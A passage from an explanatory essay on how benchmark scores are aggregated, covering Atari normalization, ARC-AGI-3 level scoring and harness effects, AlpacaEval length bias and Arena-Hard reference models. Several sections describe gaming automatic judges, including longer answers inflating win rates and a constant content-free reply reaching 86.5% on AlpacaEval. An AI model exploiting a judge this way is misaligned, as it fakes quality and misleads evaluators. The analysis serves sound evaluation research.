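Bellemare and colleagues noted that LSH looked far better than the other agents on the average "due entirely to its performance in ZAXXON". Game by game, it was one of the weaker agents. In statistical tests on each game, BASS did significantly better than LSH on 36 games and significantly worse on 17. Two of the other three agents also beat LSH, by 34 games to 18 and by 36 to 15. No one was at fault for the misranking, since the researchers had tuned their agents on five other games and kept Zaxxon for the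 final test.

Using the human beginner's scores as the reference would have reduced Zaxxon's influence. The beginner scored 820 in that game, so LSH would have been at 410% and BASS at 252%, a gap that adds less than 3 percentage points to a mean over 55 games. But Seaquest would have become the outlier, with BASS at 1,160%, because the beginner scored only 48 points more than random play there.

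Scaling scores between the worst and best of the competing agents avoids outliers, since every result falls between 0 and 1. Bellemare and colleagues also tried this and found that it hides how good the best agent is. BASS scored 1.0 on the game Venture, although none of the five agents came close to human performance there.

Outliers continued to decide rankings after human references became standard. The Go-Explore system had a higher mean human-normalized score than Agent57, an agent designed to do well across all 57 games. Fan attributes such results to a few very high scores in games that are hard to explore. Go-Explore did badly on many other games, including Breakout and Boxing.

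### Medians, middles and caps

Researchers have tried several ways to stop one game from deciding the ranking. Suppose three agents play eight games and get these human-normalized scores, in percent and sorted from worst to best:

- Agent 1: 0, 10, 40, 60, 80, 90, 120, 4,000
- Agent 2: 0, 10, 20, 120, 120, 125, 130, 135
- Agent 3: 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115

| Aggregation rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Leader |
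|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 550 | 83 | 100 | Agent 1 |
| Median | 70 | 120 | 100 | Agent 2 |
| Interquartile mean | 68 | 96 | 100 | Agent 3 |
| Capped mean | 60 | 66 | 96 | Agent 3 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 40 | 34 | 4 | Agent 3 |

The median is the middle score in the sorted list. With 57 games it is the 29th score, so an agent could drop to zero on its 28 worst games and keep the same median. Agent 2 leads by this measure even though it does very badly on three of the eight games.

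Fan also argues that developers can raise the median by adjusting an agent's settings for games near the middle, at the expense of its mean. This is arithmetically possible, but the gain may be small. If Agent 2 improved from 120 to 150 on its two middle games, its median would rise only to 127.5, because those games would move up the ranking and two others would become the middle ones. The method works best when few games have scores just above the median. Otherwise, a developer has to keep tuning the agent for more games. Fan's example is an algorithm by Hessel and colleagues that could get a high median and a poor mean in this way. But a high median with a poor mean isn't evidence of tuning, since an agent's scores can be uneven without anyone intending it.

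The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It uses half the results, while the median depends on one or two, so it is harder to raise by working on a couple of games. But it still ignores the hardest games. With 57 games, an agent can fail completely on 14 without lowering its score, and for many agents Private Eye would be among the 14.

A capped mean counts any score above 100% as 100% and any score below 0 as 0, then averages the results. Breakout can then contribute at most 1.75 points to a 57-game mean. Improving on a game where the agent already exceeds human level doesn't raise the capped mean, so developers have to work on the games where it is still below that level. Agent57's developers chose this measure because it emphasizes those games. Fan reports that Agent57 had the highest capped mean of any available agent, but that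 another agent, MuZero, had a higher ordinary mean and median. The rankings differ because Agent57 was best at avoiding failures, while MuZero scored higher on the games it was good at.

The optimality gap is the average amount by which an agent falls short of 100%, counting games above 100% as no shortfall. It equals 100% minus the capped mean unless the agent does worse than random play on some game. For such a game, the optimality gap includes the full shortfall, while the capped mean counts the score as 0.

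All of these rules still depend on how well the human played. The cap is set at the human's score, and the human's score on each game affects which games end up near the middle of the list.

### Human records and the word "superhuman"

Fan reports a case in which changing the human reference score reversed the ranking of two agents, without any change in how they played. MuZero has a much higher median than GDI-H³, an agent that Fan helped develop, when the reference is the average human score, but GDI-H³ has the higher median when the reference is the human world record for each game.

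Fan favors the world records, following earlier researchers who argued that the usual human scores underestimate what people can do. The records are a better reference for claims about the limits of human play. But Fan's own agent gains from the change. World records are also often set by players who specialize in a single game, so no human could score 100% on all 57 either.

Even when scores are measured against world records, a mean above 100% doesn't show that an agent usually beats the record, because large wins on some games can hide losses on many others. Agent57's mean is 126% of the world records and GDI-H³'s is 154%, yet Fan concludes that current agents are still far from superhuman. SABER, another version of the record-based score, caps each game at 200% of the record, which limits how much a large win can raise the mean, but such wins can still hide losses.

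Agent57 is therefore superhuman only in a narrow sense. It scored above the usual human reference on each of the 57 games, which is a stronger result than a high average, but it didn't beat the best human players on every game. It also needed far more practice than any human. Fan converts Agent57's 100 billion frames of training data into nearly 53 years of continuous play, and proposes a limit of 200 million frames, or about 39 days, for comparing agents.

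### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a level

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, directly measures how quickly a player learns. It consists of 135 small puzzle games, each with several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player needs, rather than points earned, with the number needed by people who were also seeing the game for the first time.

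ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the score for each level that an AI system completes as

(human baseline actions / AI's actions)²

To set the human baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it from fewest actions to most and takes the middle person's action count. When the number of people is even, it takes the higher of the two middle counts. If four people finish a level in 14, 18, 20 and 31 actions, the baseline is 20. An AI system that also takes 20 actions scores 100%. One that takes 25 scores (20/25)², or 64%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. A system that doesn't complete the level scores 0.

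A system that finishes in 10 actions would get 400% by this formula, but ARC Prize limits the score for a level to 115%. The formula in the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text and the current documentation give 115% as the maximum.

Each game's score is an average of its level scores weighted by level number, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. If an AI system scores 115%, 100%, 100%, 64% and 25% on the first five levels and fails the sixth, its weighted total is 1.15 + 2 + 3 + 2.56 + 1.25 = 9.96, and its game score is 9.96/21, or 47%. ARC Prize also caps the game score at the weighted share of levels the system completed, which here is 15/21, or 71%. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

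### Why the designers chose these rules

*ARC-AGI-3* explains each of these rules. Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from dominating the score. In one game, people needed about 50 actions for the sixth level and fewer than 5 for the first, so if actions were added up across levels, a slightly inefficient sixth level would outweigh the entire first level. Total running time had the same problem in the SPEC debate, where one long program decided the result.

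The level weights reduce the influence of the early levels, which are deliberately easy and which a system can sometimes complete by chance. The cap addresses the problem that Zaxxon caused on Atari. If people need 20 actions and an AI system finds an exploit that needs only 2, the ratio is 10, and without the cap that one level would dominate the game's score.

The designers square the ratio because they thought a plain ratio was too generous to wasteful play, since a system that needs twice as many actions as a person would still get 50%. That judgment can change which system ranks first. In six-level games, a system that completes every level but always takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels but never completes the fourth scores 6/21, or 29%, and ranks higher. With a plain ratio, the first system would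 lead by 50% to 29%.

Squaring also strengthens the hidden weights, because doubling a level's human baseline multiplies every uncapped score on that level by four. Suppose two levels in different games have equal weight, and system A takes 20 actions on the first and 40 on the second, while system B takes 40 and 20. If the human baselines are 20 and 10, A averages 53% and B 25%. If the baselines are 10 and 20, A averages 25% and B 53%. The rule is therefore reference-dependent, although the cap makes any one level's effect far smaller than on Atari.

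To save money, ARC Prize also stops a system in official runs once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. A level completed at exactly that point would earn only 4%, so the paper calls the effect on scores negligible. That is true for strong models, but it was less clear at launch, when the four models on the official leaderboard scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. Without the limit, a model that needed six times the human baseline for the first level of every six-level game would have earned about 0.13% for those levels, more than the lowest score on the board. It could also have attempted the second level.

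### Who the human players were

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a testing center in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that they received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed all of its levels.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on this selection and does not mean that a typical person would score 100%. In the results ARC Prize has published for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one of the games solved it, while only two of the twelve who tried another did. When the benchmark came out, the paper's summary compared this 100% with AI scores below 1%. The human figure counts games that at least two people completed, while the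 AI scores also penalize every wasted action. The Decoder, an AI news site, cautioned at the time that the benchmark did not measure people and machines on the same scale.

ARC Prize first used the second-best human on each level as the baseline and capped level scores at 100%. In April 2026 it switched to a less strict baseline, the median human, and raised the cap to 115%. ARC Prize said it changed the baseline because, on at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly that could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline close to the best run measured luck as well as reasoning. It said it raised the cap because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not get 100%, since the extra performance on the other levels didn't count.

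The change raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. One reason the effect was small, at least for people, may be that the two baselines often coincide. When only two or three people complete a level, the second-best of them is also the median as ARC Prize defines it. When ten people complete it, the baseline moves from second place to sixth. The new rule is more lenient mainly on levels that most people can finish. On the hardest levels, which carry the most weight, the "median human" is still the median of only the few people who finished.

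The baseline may also understate how efficient people can be. People earned the bonus for solving a game and got nothing extra for using fewer actions. The instructions for both people and AI systems gave winning as the goal and didn't mention efficiency. But AI developers have known the scoring rule since the benchmark came out and can train their models to use fewer actions. No one has shown how much this difference affects the scores.

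### What counts as an action

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time and run its own tools before each move without lowering its score. The designers intended this. They treat the number of actions as a stand-in for several resources, including time, computing power and risk, and they publish the cost of each run next to its score.

The rule gives developers a strong incentive to have their models reason more instead of relying on trial and error, and so far this has also saved money. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that in the foundation's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort for about $48,000 and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000. More reasoning made each game shorter, so each game needed fewer calls to the model.

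The same model scored 99.9% in a different setup. An AI model plays through software called a harness, which shows it the game and passes on its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter, another harness, preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% with the provider adapter and 62.7% in the standard harness. Both scores use the same human baseline, so the 36-point gap comes from the harness.

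OpenAI had raised this issue in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official test. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used a standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has a good point about comparing models with each other, but OpenAI also has one about comparing them with people, because the human players in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

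The foundation has better grounds for excluding harnesses built for particular games. Its researchers commissioned some of these, based on three of the public games, and then tried them on the others. One harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation also released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore says that the official leaderboard will never report results on the public games. These demonstrations by the organizers show that gaming would raise scores, but not that any competitor has done it.

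### Scores at the ceiling

Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly from 0.50% for the best model at launch. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by the summer, beating the previous record of 7.8%. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

The order is different in the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads there with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%, and that GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with the provider adapter. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, scores 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. Which model is best at these games therefore depends on how much of its memory a model may keep.

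An AI system can score 100% without matching the median human on every level, although ARC Prize says a score of 100% means the system matched or beat the median human on all of them. Since April, a surplus on one level can make up for a deficit on another in the same game. In a six-level game, a system that scores 115% on each of the first five levels can take about 26% more actions than the human baseline on the last and still get 100%. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect total, and by ARC Prize's count it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

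The caps also make it hard to compare models that beat the human baseline. On Atari, Agent57 had the best capped mean while other agents scored much higher on individual games, but the capped score did not reflect that difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a system that matches the human baseline on every level gets 100%, the same score as a system that needs half as many actions.

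## AlpacaEval: win rates against one fixed model

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge whether a candidate model's answer to a user's request is better than the answer from one fixed reference model. It needs a judge because many different answers could be good when a user asks, for example, how the US states got their names. Such answers can't be scored automatically the way an Atari game can, or by counting moves as ARC Prize does.

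Li, Zhang, Dubois and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaEval*, present the benchmark as a cheap stand-in for human evaluation during model development. A run costs less than $10, takes less than three minutes and has four steps:

1. The candidate model answers 805 instructions, which come from five older collections of prompts.
2. The software pairs each answer with the reference model's stored answer to the same instruction.
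3. The judge reads the instruction and both answers and picks the better one. The software randomizes the order of the answers, because judges tend to favor the one they see first.
4. The score is the share of instructions on which the judge picks the candidate. Identical answers count as half a win, so the reference model itself gets 50%.

At first, each comparison counted as a win or a loss. Since version 2.0, the score has been the average probability that the judge prefers the candidate's answer, so a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a win.

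### From text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 Turbo

AlpacaEval first used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the reference model and GPT-4 as the judge. On January 3, 2024, Li and colleagues made GPT-4 Turbo both the reference and the judge, partly to make the benchmark harder. The table shows win rates for five models before and after the change. The newer figures come from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) and *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by Klu, a company that makes tools for AI developers.

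| Model | 2023: text-davinci-003 as reference, GPT-4 as judge | 2024: GPT-4 Turbo as reference and judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Claude | 88.4% | 17.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 70.4% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |
| text-davinci-001 | 15.2% | 2.8% |

Against the old reference, GPT-4 already won 95.3% of its comparisons, so even a perfect model could have led it by only 4.7 points. The new reference left more room at the top, but the weaker models' win rates were now close together near zero. Alpaca 7B, a small open model, led text-davinci-001 by 11.3 points on the old leaderboard and trailed it by 0.2 points on the new one. A gap of 0.2 points is worth less than two of the 805 instructions, so the two models were practically tied. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the change was due to the reference, because Li and colleagues replaced the judge, its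 prompt and the scoring method at the same time.

### What a win rate rewards

As with any win rate, the margin of each win doesn't count. Suppose we rated answers from 0 to 10 and the reference model got 7 on every instruction. Model A gets 7.1 on 600 instructions and 3 on the other 205. Model B gets 10 on 305 and 6.9 on the other 500. A's average rating is 6.1 and B's is 8.1, but A's win rate is 75% and B's is 38%.

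Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by improving an answer from 3 to 6.9, but improving it from 6.9 to 7.1 earns a full win. A developer would therefore benefit from finding the instructions on which a model narrowly loses and ignoring those on which it fails badly. The instructions and reference answers are public, so a developer could do this, but there is no evidence that anyone has. An advantage of the rule over averages of ratios is that one instruction can move the score by at most 1/805, or 0.12 points, so no single task can decide the ranking as Zaxxon did on Atari.

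Averaging the judge's probabilities, instead of counting each comparison as a win or a loss, can change how models rank. Suppose the judge gives one model's answers a probability of 0.6 on 70% of the instructions and 0.1 on the rest. That model wins 70% of the comparisons, but its average probability is 45%. A second model that gets 0.95 on half of the instructions and 0.2 on the other half wins only 50%, but its average is 57.5%. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports both the win count and the average because both are official AlpacaEval 2.0 metrics. Neither metric measures how much better an answer is, since a judge can be almost certain that one answer is better even when the only difference is that it avoids a single mistake.

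### Longer answers

Li and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, against crowd-workers on about 650 instructions with four human verdicts each. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, more often than a single crowd-worker did (65.7%). But a rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time. When one answer was clearly longer, GPT-4 picked it 68% of the time and crowd-workers 64%.

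AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people also tend to prefer longer answers. That was defensible for a tool they had built to monitor their own models. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, other developers had a reason to make their models' answers far longer than people would want.

Dubois and colleagues measured the effect by giving models one extra instruction. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, its win rate fell to 22.9%. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when asked for detail, which put it above GPT-4's ordinary score of 23.6%.

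In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) conclude that length helps mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. When they repeated GPT-4 Turbo's answers three times over, the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. A one-paragraph prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers to 70.2%. The same prompt raised the win rate of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 34.3% to 56.5%. Part of the gain may be deserved, since some users would prefer the more detailed answers, but the prompt moved Llama 3 70B past the reference model without any change to the model itself.

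Similar gains appeared on the public leaderboard. By March 2024, developers had trained several small open models on the ratings of PairRM, a program that predicts which of two answers a reader would prefer. One of these models, from the company Snorkel, generated 16 answers to each instruction and used the one PairRM rated highest. Its win rate was 34.9%, compared with 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus and 23.6% for GPT-4. Yet Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were among the leaders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The Snorkel model's answers were almost twice as long as those of Claude 3 Opus. Dubois and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with open models having exploited the length bias. It does not show that the developers intended this, since a model trained on preferences will learn to write longer answers even if nobody asks for them.

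### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues therefore estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference's. They fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting probabilities, to the judge's verdicts. With the reference fixed, the predicted probability that the candidate wins on a given instruction is

logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ),

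where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The three terms are:

- **Model:** θ is the candidate's general strength relative to the reference.
- **Length:** d is the candidate's answer length minus the reference's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off, so each further stretch of text adds less. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects this candidate's results.
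- **Instruction:** γ measures how difficult the instruction is for the reference, and ψ how strongly that difficulty affects the candidate's chances.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Estimate γ for each instruction from the results of all models together.
2. Keep those values fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately.
3. Set the length term to zero and recalculate the probability of a win on each instruction.
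4. Average these probabilities over the 805 instructions.

Suppose on one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.5, φ is 1, and the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted chance of a win is logistic(0.26), or 57%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.5), or 38%, so the extra length changes the predicted winner.

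The result still behaves like a win rate. The reference gets 50%, and if model A scores 30% against model B, B scores 70% against A. Because step 2 treats each model separately, adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. AlpacaEval made this the default score on March 12, 2024. The table shows how the change affected some leading models, with lengths in characters.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
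|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6% | 38.1% | up 8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model with PairRM | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral model with PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |

Dubois and colleagues compared the old and new rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Over 38 models, the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, was 0.94 for the old ranking and 0.98 for the new one. The sample was small, and the improvement was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

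The score also became less sensitive to instructions about length. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged from 41.9% when told to be concise to 51.6% when told to be detailed, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% before. Across the tested models, the typical variation relative to a model's average score fell from 25% to 10%. The improvement was uneven in percentage points. Claude 2.1's range fell from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5's grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. Part of the drop in relative variation comes from higher average scores.

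Length control could also allow a new kind of gaming. A developer could cut all but a model's best answers down to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They now apply a mild penalty to large values of φ, which lowers the second figure to 12.2%. Even without the penalty, the trick lowered GPT-4's score in this test, because its full answers have a length-controlled win rate of at least 30%. Nobody is known to have used the trick on the leaderboard.

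### What length control leaves uncorrected

The regression removes only the bias it includes. When only one of the two answers had a list, GPT-4 as judge picked that answer 69% of the time, compared with 61% for the crowd-workers. Li and colleagues found that automatic judges give more weight to style than to content such as factual accuracy. A developer could add a term for each such bias, but only after someone had identified and measured it.

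Comparing models at equal length may also be a mistake. If a longer answer is better because it covers more of the question, the regression can remove credit that the model deserves. Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which instead compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This measures the judge's preference at similar lengths directly, whereas the regression only estimates it. AdapAlpaca needs several reference answers for each instruction, and it also gives a model no credit for choosing a better length.

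A larger problem is training aimed at automatic judges. In preference tuning, a model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, often by another AI model. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (October 2026) compares such methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model. It reports that one method, SimPO, raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 51.9%, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo gets against itself. On the public board, a tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B reached 76.7%, while GPT-4o, a much larger model near the top of Chatbot Arena in mid-2024, had 57.5%. These figures are length-controlled, so long answers are unlikely to be the main reason the tuned models score so high.

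Gains of this kind can disappear on another test. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, to test eight models that an earlier study had tuned from Llama 3 8B, with the newer GPT-4.1 as judge. The starting model scored 26.4%, and all eight tuned versions scored lower, between 7.7% and 22.4%, although tuning had improved results on AlpacaEval. *LSC-DPO* treats the new Arena-Hard results as not comparable with older ones and relies on AlpacaEval and another benchmark, MT-Bench, for its main results. A new judge could change the scores, but if tuning had made the models generally better at answering, a competent judge shouldn't have scored all eight below the untuned model. Because both the questions and the judge changed, the results don't show whether the tuned models had fitted AlpacaEval's questions or its judge too closely.

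Researchers may also tune their choices to the benchmark unintentionally. *AdaDPO* (2026) reports the best of 16 settings for each method it compares. Picking the highest of 16 noisy scores tends to overstate performance, though the paper did this for every method. The paper's new method led on AlpacaEval, but the older method, DPO, led on Arena-Hard by less than the margin of error.

The judge can fail much more badly than this. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng et al., 2024) showed that giving the same reply to every prompt, with no useful content, could get a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, the highest score on the leaderboard.

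### Faults of the judge and faults of the reference

A more accurate judge would solve only some of these problems. The preference for long answers and lists and the high score for a constant reply both come from the judge, so they would remain even if every model were compared with every other model, with the same judge.

Even with a perfect judge, a win rate would ignore the size of each win. Strong models would still score close together against a weak reference, as would weak models against a strong one. Win rates based on human verdicts would have the same faults. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with crowd-workers tests the judge and does not show whether win rates against one reference are a good way to evaluate models. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found that changing the reference affected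 the ranking about as much as changing the judge.

Some faults arise from the judge and the reference together. The judge favors longer answers, but the reference determines which answers count as longer. GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers averaged 2,049 characters, so most leading commercial models, whose answers averaged under 1,600, were at a disadvantage. A shorter reference would have given them an advantage on many instructions. Inconsistent verdicts also do more harm when every score depends on comparisons with one opponent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences on AlpacaEval can be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), most often among models of similar strength.

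Using GPT-4 Turbo as both reference and judge could introduce bias, but the evidence so far is reassuring. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. The scores differed, but all three judges produced the same ranking. Claude 3 Opus preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own, giving itself a win rate of 43.3%. But the five models clearly differed in strength, which made them easy to rank, and a judge's preference for its own style could still affect the ranking of close rivals.

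### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

Klu reports that the public leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024, so it includes none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. No one can now reproduce its scores through OpenAI's ordinary service, because the judge was gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists with shutdown dates of March 26 and October 23, 2026. The project stored the reference answers, but scoring a new model requires a different judge. AlpacaEval added GPT-4.1 as an option in August 2025, and Klu warns that GPT-4.1's verdicts are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

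Researchers who develop preference-tuning methods still use the benchmark heavily. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its primary measure, and *LSC-DPO* does the same for its AlpacaEval results. EvalScope, a current evaluation toolkit, offers AlpacaEval without length control, so its users get the score that is easiest to raise with long answers.

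The procedure now varies from paper to paper. To save money, *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses only the first 200 instructions. That may be enough to separate very different models, but when win rates are near 50%, the standard error grows from about 1.8 points to 3.5, which is larger than many differences between tuning methods. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) compares its models with text-davinci-003, the reference that AlpacaEval replaced in January 2024. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares each tuned model with its own untuned version and uses GPT-4.1 mini as judge. This is a sensible way to measure what the tuning added, but it can't rank models tuned from different starting versions. A win rate of 50% therefore means parity with GPT-4 Turbo in some papers, parity with text-davinci-003 in another, and no improvement from tuning in a third.

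## Arena-Hard: what changes when the fixed model is swapped

AlpacaEval's developers changed the reference model and the judge at the same time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference model on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder questions. They kept the questions, answers and judge the same and ranked 22 models 22 times, using a different reference model each time.

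### How Arena-Hard works

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe the original version of Arena-Hard in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, removed duplicates and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. They kept prompts with at least six of the seven, dropped topics with a low average score, and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics, for a total of 500.

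The judge writes its own answer to a prompt, then compares the candidate's answer with the reference model's on a five-point scale, from a clear win for one to a clear win for the other. It does this twice, swapping the order of the answers, so each model gets 1,000 verdicts for about $20. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) explains that a clear win counts as three wins, a slight win as one and a tie as half. Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard therefore gives some credit for the size of a win.

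Arena-Hard originally compared models with an early version of GPT-4. Version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts, about half coding and half mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. It compares models with OpenAI's o3-mini on the hard prompts and with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). A score of 50% means parity with a different model on each part. A model that scores 60% on creative writing and 40% on hard prompts doesn't necessarily write better than it reasons, because it may have faced a weaker opponent in creative writing.

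### Twenty-two references

To get a standard for checking the 22 rankings, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared every model with every other model on all 750 prompts. Each of five judges, all open models, made 173,250 comparisons across the 231 pairs of models, for a total of 866,250.

They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings get 1 and unrelated ones get about 0. The table shows results for some of the references, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The human ranking comes from Chatbot Arena's scores in September 2025. The last column shows how often two models got different verdicts against the reference on the same prompt.

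| Reference model | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with human ranking | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .957 | .514 | 57.8% |
| o3-mini | .948 | .486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | .905 | .581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .827 | .448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | .818 | .324 | 45.5% |
| Average of all 22 | .901 | .480 | 57.1% |

With Gemma 3 27B as the reference, the ranking orders 5 of the 231 model pairs differently from the all-pairs ranking. With o3, the strongest of the 22 models, as the reference, it orders 21 pairs differently. The ranking based on o3 also puts 34% of pairs in the opposite order to the human ranking, compared with 21% for the ranking based on Qwen3 32B.

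With all five judges, o3 was the worst reference, whether measured against the all-pairs ranking or the human one. Its agreement with the all-pairs ranking fell to .662 when GPT-OSS 120B was the judge. The best reference varied by judge, and Gemma 3 27B led with DeepSeek-V3 but reached only .835 with GPT-OSS 20B. These results are therefore better evidence about which models to avoid as references than about which one to choose. The official reference for hard prompts, o3-mini, did well with most of the judges.

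Agreement with people is low even for good references. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking agreed with the human ranking at only .495, and six of the 22 single references did better with one eleventh as many pairings. The all-pairs ranking is a reasonable standard for the judge's preferences but a poor one for people's. A better reference removes one source of error but does not correct the judge's disagreements with people.

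The same pattern appeared on AlpacaEval's prompts, where Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 11 models. Agreement with the all-pairs ranking was highest, at .964, for two mid-level models, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, and lowest, at .600, for Falcon 40B, a weak model. It was .782 for a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo.

### Why very strong and very weak references do badly

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. If o3 is the reference and the leaderboard counts only wins and losses, every candidate loses on those prompts, so the ranking depends on the other 250 or so. A very weak reference causes the same problem because nearly every model beats it.

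Suppose that on some prompt a share p of the candidates beats the reference and the rest lose. Two randomly chosen candidates then get different results with a probability of about 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when half of the candidates win, 18% when one in ten wins, and zero when none do. Under these assumptions, a single reference can separate at most about half of the pairs on any prompt, and only if about half of the candidates beat it.

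The last column of the table exceeds 50% for most references because it uses all five verdicts, which separate slight losses from clear ones. This also explains how o3 gets 45.5% when a rival beats it on only a third of the prompts. But the study's rankings counted only wins, ties and losses. Arena-Hard's official scoring gives clear wins more weight, so it would probably recover some of the information those rankings lost with o3 as the reference.

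The strength of the reference also affects which improvements raise a model's score the most. Against a very strong reference, a developer gains most from prompts the model is already close to winning, usually its best ones, while against a very weak reference, only prompts on which the model still fails can add wins. A reference in the middle of the field today will become weak as better models join the leaderboard, and the organizers will then have to replace it.

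### How many prompts close models need

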